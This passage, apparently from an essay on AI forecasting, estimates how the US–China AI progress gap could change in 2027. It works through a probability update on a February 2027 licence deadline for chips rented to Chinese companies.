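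Faster American research could change the forecast more than either. If AI doubled the pace of American progress throughout 2027 and China's pace stayed the same, a four-month gap at the start of the year would grow to eight months by the end.

The forecast should also change as evidence arrives. An early test is the February 2027 licence deadline for data centres that rent American chips to Chinese companies. A forecaster might put the chance that Washington grants very few licences at 80 percent under the tight policy, 40 percent under the mixed one and 10 percent under the loose one. If Washington does grant very few, the probability of the tight policy rises from 30 to 52 percent, and the expected gap grows to about seven months.
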